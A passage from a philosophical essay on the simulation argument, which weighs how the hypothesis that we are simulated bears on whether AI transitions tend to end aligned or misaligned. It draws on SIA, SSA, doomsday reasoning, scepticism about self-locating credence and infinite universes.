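Even if we were simulated, we might still be able to learn about base reality. If the simulators studied their own universe and built its laws into ours, our physicists would have found different laws had the simulators' laws been different. By studying our universe, they would also learn about the one outside, just as someone can learn about a country from an accurate map without visiting it.

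An AI that wanted to forecast its rivals, as in Miller and Turchin's argument, would have good reason to copy whatever affects how people build AI, even if it faked the stars. However, our reasons for thinking that simulators have this purpose come from studying our own world, and that evidence is more likely to be good if they do want accuracy. This story is consistent, but so is one in which simulators have different physics and purposes we could never guess.

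Schwarz asks what justifies any view about the simulators' aims. He even questions whether anyone must be running the program, since a suitable computer could form by chance. Another philosopher thinks an argument is much weaker if its defender has to say that nobody knows why the simulators would do such a thing. A participant in an older online discussion argued that we can guess at the simulators' motives if they resemble our descendants, but if they don't, we lose our reason for thinking anyone would simulate us.

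We can estimate how much this uncertainty weakens the inference about alignment. Start with even credence in H1 and H2. Give 50% to the possibility that base reality resembles our world closely enough for the rates of 10 and 1,000 to hold. Give the other 50% to an unfamiliar base reality, about which our guesses are worthless, and where we have no reason to expect more simulated people under one hypothesis than the other. If we are simulated, SIA then gives these results:

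| Simulated people per unsimulated person in an unfamiliar base reality | Credence in H2 |
|---|---|
| 9 | 87% |
| 900 | 63% |
| 90,000 | 50.2% |

If we were sure that base reality resembled our world, the figure would be 88%. How far it falls below that depends on how often simulators in universes unlike ours create people who see a world like ours. If they rarely do, then seeing such a world is evidence that the simulators' own world is like ours, and the figure stays close to 88%. The inference is worthless if they do it constantly. I know of no way to estimate how often they do it from inside a simulation.

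Simulations within simulations make it harder to learn about the world outside. In Thomas's example, 10,000 of the 10,100 simulated worlds are two levels below the unsimulated world. If each set of simulators has a 70% chance of copying some feature faithfully, the chance that both do is 49%.

### Are most minds right about where they are?

One sceptic raises a different objection. A mature civilization could run minds that know where they are or minds that falsely believe they live in the 21st century, and both take about the same amount of computing. She asks why it would use radically more computing on the misled ones. She concludes that, on average, most minds who think they are at a given place in the universe are right, and guesses that they outnumber the mistaken ones by at least 1,000 to one.

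Some readers replied that she should count only the minds that think they are in base reality. Suppose each base civilization simulates 100,000 others. In 100 of these, the people think they are in base reality, and in the other 99,900 they know they are simulated. Nearly all civilizations are then right about their status, but 100 of the 101 that think they are in base reality, as we do, are wrong.

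Another reader imagines a trillion humans living before simulations become affordable. Their descendants create 10¹⁸ virtual minds, and one in 10,000 of these is misled into thinking it lives before the age of simulations. That makes 100 trillion misled minds, so about 99% of those who believe this are mistaken, even though more than 99.9% of all minds are right about their place in history. For people with our evidence to have 1,000-to-one odds of being right, at most one virtual mind in a billion could be misled.

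The sceptic answered the first of these replies by saying that she doesn't count minds as being in simulations if they know their situation, and she repeated her question about resources. The question is fair, but very few people live in the years before an AI transition compared with everyone who might live afterwards. A civilization could therefore mislead a negligible share of its minds and still have them outnumber the people who really lived in those years. Her conclusion holds for our own period only if that share is extraordinarily small, which it might be, since nobody knows whether mature civilizations want these simulations at all.

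If she is right about our period, we probably aren't simulated. But being simulated would still be evidence about alignment. As we saw, making simulations rarer under both H1 and H2 leaves that evidence unchanged under SIA and strengthens it under SSA.

### Worlds that look simulated

The critic who compared simulating us to arranging stones in prime-numbered piles also thinks most simulations would look like simulations from the inside. Some would have no history, and in others the simulator might appear as a god. Our world has a coherent past going back to the Big Bang, as an unsimulated world would. He therefore thinks Bostrom's argument requires that most simulations be ancestor simulations, not just that there be many of them.

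The observation does count against our being simulated, but the stated requirement is too strong. Suppose there are a million simulated people for every unsimulated one, and only one in 1,000 of them lives in a world without obvious signs. A person who sees no signs can rule out being one of the other 999,000, which leaves odds of 1,000 to one that they are simulated, even though 99.9% of simulations have obvious signs. The odds depend on how many people in convincing simulations there are for each unsimulated person. If simulators instead ran ten billion revealing simulations for each convincing one, the critic would be right.

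His point affects the evidence about alignment only if one kind of simulator hides the signs more often than the other. A civilization that cares about the people it simulates might prefer to tell them the truth. With both rates at 1,000, suppose 10% of the people created by aligned simulators see no signs, compared with 90% of those created by misaligned AIs. That leaves 170 such people for each unsimulated one under H1 and 730 under H2, so SIA gives H2 a probability of 81%. In this case, the absence of signs gives us some evidence for H2 that we wouldn't otherwise have had.

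### Doomsday reasoning against simulations

*Why Doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments* (Richmond, 2017) uses the older doomsday argument, about the total number of people who will ever live, against Bostrom. Richmond builds a "Doomsday lottery" argument for resisting Bostrom's conclusions, and says it needs no principle of indifference and uses sturdier reference classes.

A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of reasoning conflict. Suppose you give equal credence to two futures, one with 200 billion minds in total, none of them simulated, and one with 200 trillion, almost all simulated. If you take it as known that you are among the first 200 billion, SSA favours the future without simulations by 1,000 to one. A defender of the simulation argument replies that you know only that you *seem* to be among the first 200 billion. If everyone in the larger future also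 seems to be early, your position doesn't favour either future. The dispute therefore depends on whether we may treat our place in history as part of our evidence, much as Birch's argument depends on whether we may treat having hands that way.

Doomsday reasoning wouldn't restore optimism about alignment. It counts against every hypothesis with very many minds, including those with enormous aligned populations, which is why a wider reference class favoured H2 in the earlier calculation. But Richmond thinks anthropic reasoning can and should avoid accepting either the doomsday argument or the simulation argument. On that view, we should set aside both our credence that we are simulated and the adjustments to H1 and H2 based on it.

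### Refusing to ask which copy you are

Some philosophers reject a step that all these calculations share. In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson sets out five ways to read Bostrom's indifference principle, which says we should think ourselves equally likely to be any of the people we might be. He argues that two are false, two don't lead to Bostrom's conclusion, and the last leads to it only with an extra assumption that we have no reason to believe.

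Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes further and argues that there is never a rationally compelling way to assign what she calls pure self-locating credences. These are credences about which person you are when one world contains several people in your position. By contrast, in one of her examples, you wake up without an alarm and wonder what time it is. You woke up at only one time, so you are uncertain which of several possible worlds is the real one, and ordinary probability can deal with that. Adlam thinks that the numbers we assign in the pure case just encode our practical goals.

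She supports this by appealing to Bertrand's paradox, in which treating possibilities as equally likely gives different answers depending on how we describe them. A standard example is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every side length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides under six inches. That share falls to a quarter if every face area is equally likely, and to an eighth if every volume is. Simulations can raise a similar problem. Suppose there is one unsimulated history with eight billion people and nine simulated ones with 10,000 conscious people each. If we treat histories equally, the chance that ours is simulated is 90%. If we treat people equally, it is about 0.001%. Bostrom says his principle avoids such paradoxes because it concerns only which observer you are. On that principle, we should count people in this example, but a critic like Adlam can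 still ask why observers are the right thing to count.

A participant in one online discussion holds the more radical view that you are all of your copies, located everywhere they are, and that no random process picks you from among them. On this view, losing a few copies matters little, and "Am I the simulated one?" has no answer when some copies are simulated and others aren't.

Another writer on decision theory has defended a similar position since 2010. He argues that we shouldn't use probabilities for this kind of uncertainty, and should make decisions as all our copies at once, with our values determining how much each copy matters. In 2010 he noted that someone might care most about the unsimulated copy, whose choices could have the most far-reaching consequences, and so act mostly as if it were the only copy.

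Fifteen years later, he gave about equal weight to influencing the multiverse through simulated copies and through unsimulated ones. One reason was that some universes probably have far more computing power than ours and so could run more simulations. He also saw more possible motives for running them, including trade, entertainment, altruism and the search for philosophical ideas. He mentioned good fortune in his life that seemed more likely in a simulation. Finally, he thought our civilization was more likely to go through its AI transition blindly, which made influence over base reality seem less valuable.

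His weights measure how much each kind of copy matters to him and aren't estimates of how transitions end. Using them as evidence about alignment would also be partly circular, because pessimism about our own transition helped raise the weight on simulations.

If we reject self-locating probability, we can't make the inference in the form we have used so far. That form starts by supposing that we are simulated, which treats us as belonging to only one group of copies, and a person who is all the copies can't suppose that. But whether transitions usually go well is a question about the world as a whole, and a person can still ask whether somebody with exactly their experiences is more likely to exist under H1 or H2.

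The answer depends on the size of the universe. With rates of 10 and 1,000, there are 109 people, simulated or not, for each unsimulated person under H1, and 802 under H2. Suppose everyone has the same tiny chance of having exactly your experiences.

- If the universe is so small that even one such person would be a surprise under both hypotheses, H2 is about 7.4 times as likely to contain one. Its probability rises from 50% to 88%, as it did under SIA.
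- If you would expect 0.01 unsimulated people with your experiences, H1 contains at least one person like you with a probability of 66% and H2 almost certainly does. H2 gets 60%.
- If you would expect one or more unsimulated people like that, both hypotheses practically guarantee that you exist, and H2 stays at 50%.

### Infinite universes

Many cosmologists take seriously the possibility that the universe is infinite. If it is, the fraction of people who are simulated could depend on the order in which we count them. We could list two simulated people, then one unsimulated person, and repeat that pattern so that everybody has a place on the list, which would make the fraction two thirds. We could also list one simulated person for every two unsimulated ones, still without leaving anybody out, and the fraction would be one third.

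Thomas assumes a finite number of people in his reference class for this reason. Bostrom sets infinite worlds aside in his original paper, but he later suggested handling them by taking a sphere, working out the fraction of people inside it who are simulated, and finding the value that fraction approaches as the sphere grows. This gives an answer if the simulations are spread fairly evenly through space. It gives no obvious answer for universes that don't share a space with ours, and there is no agreed method for those.

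SIA also can't compare H1 and H2 in an infinite world, because both hypotheses then predict infinitely many people in our situation. Counting people per unit of volume would restore the ratio of 801 to 108, but the result would then depend on that choice. According to *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, some conclusions may still hold in infinite scenarios if we assume only indifference between observers who can't tell themselves apart. Others need further assumptions, such as that a hypothesis is more likely if it implies more copies of you.

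The need for a counting rule weakens this inference, but other inferences have the same problem. Cosmologists need the same kind of rule to say what a theory of an infinite universe predicts we will see. Our original question needs one too, because if there are infinitely many AI transitions in base reality, "most of them end aligned" has no meaning until we say how to count them.
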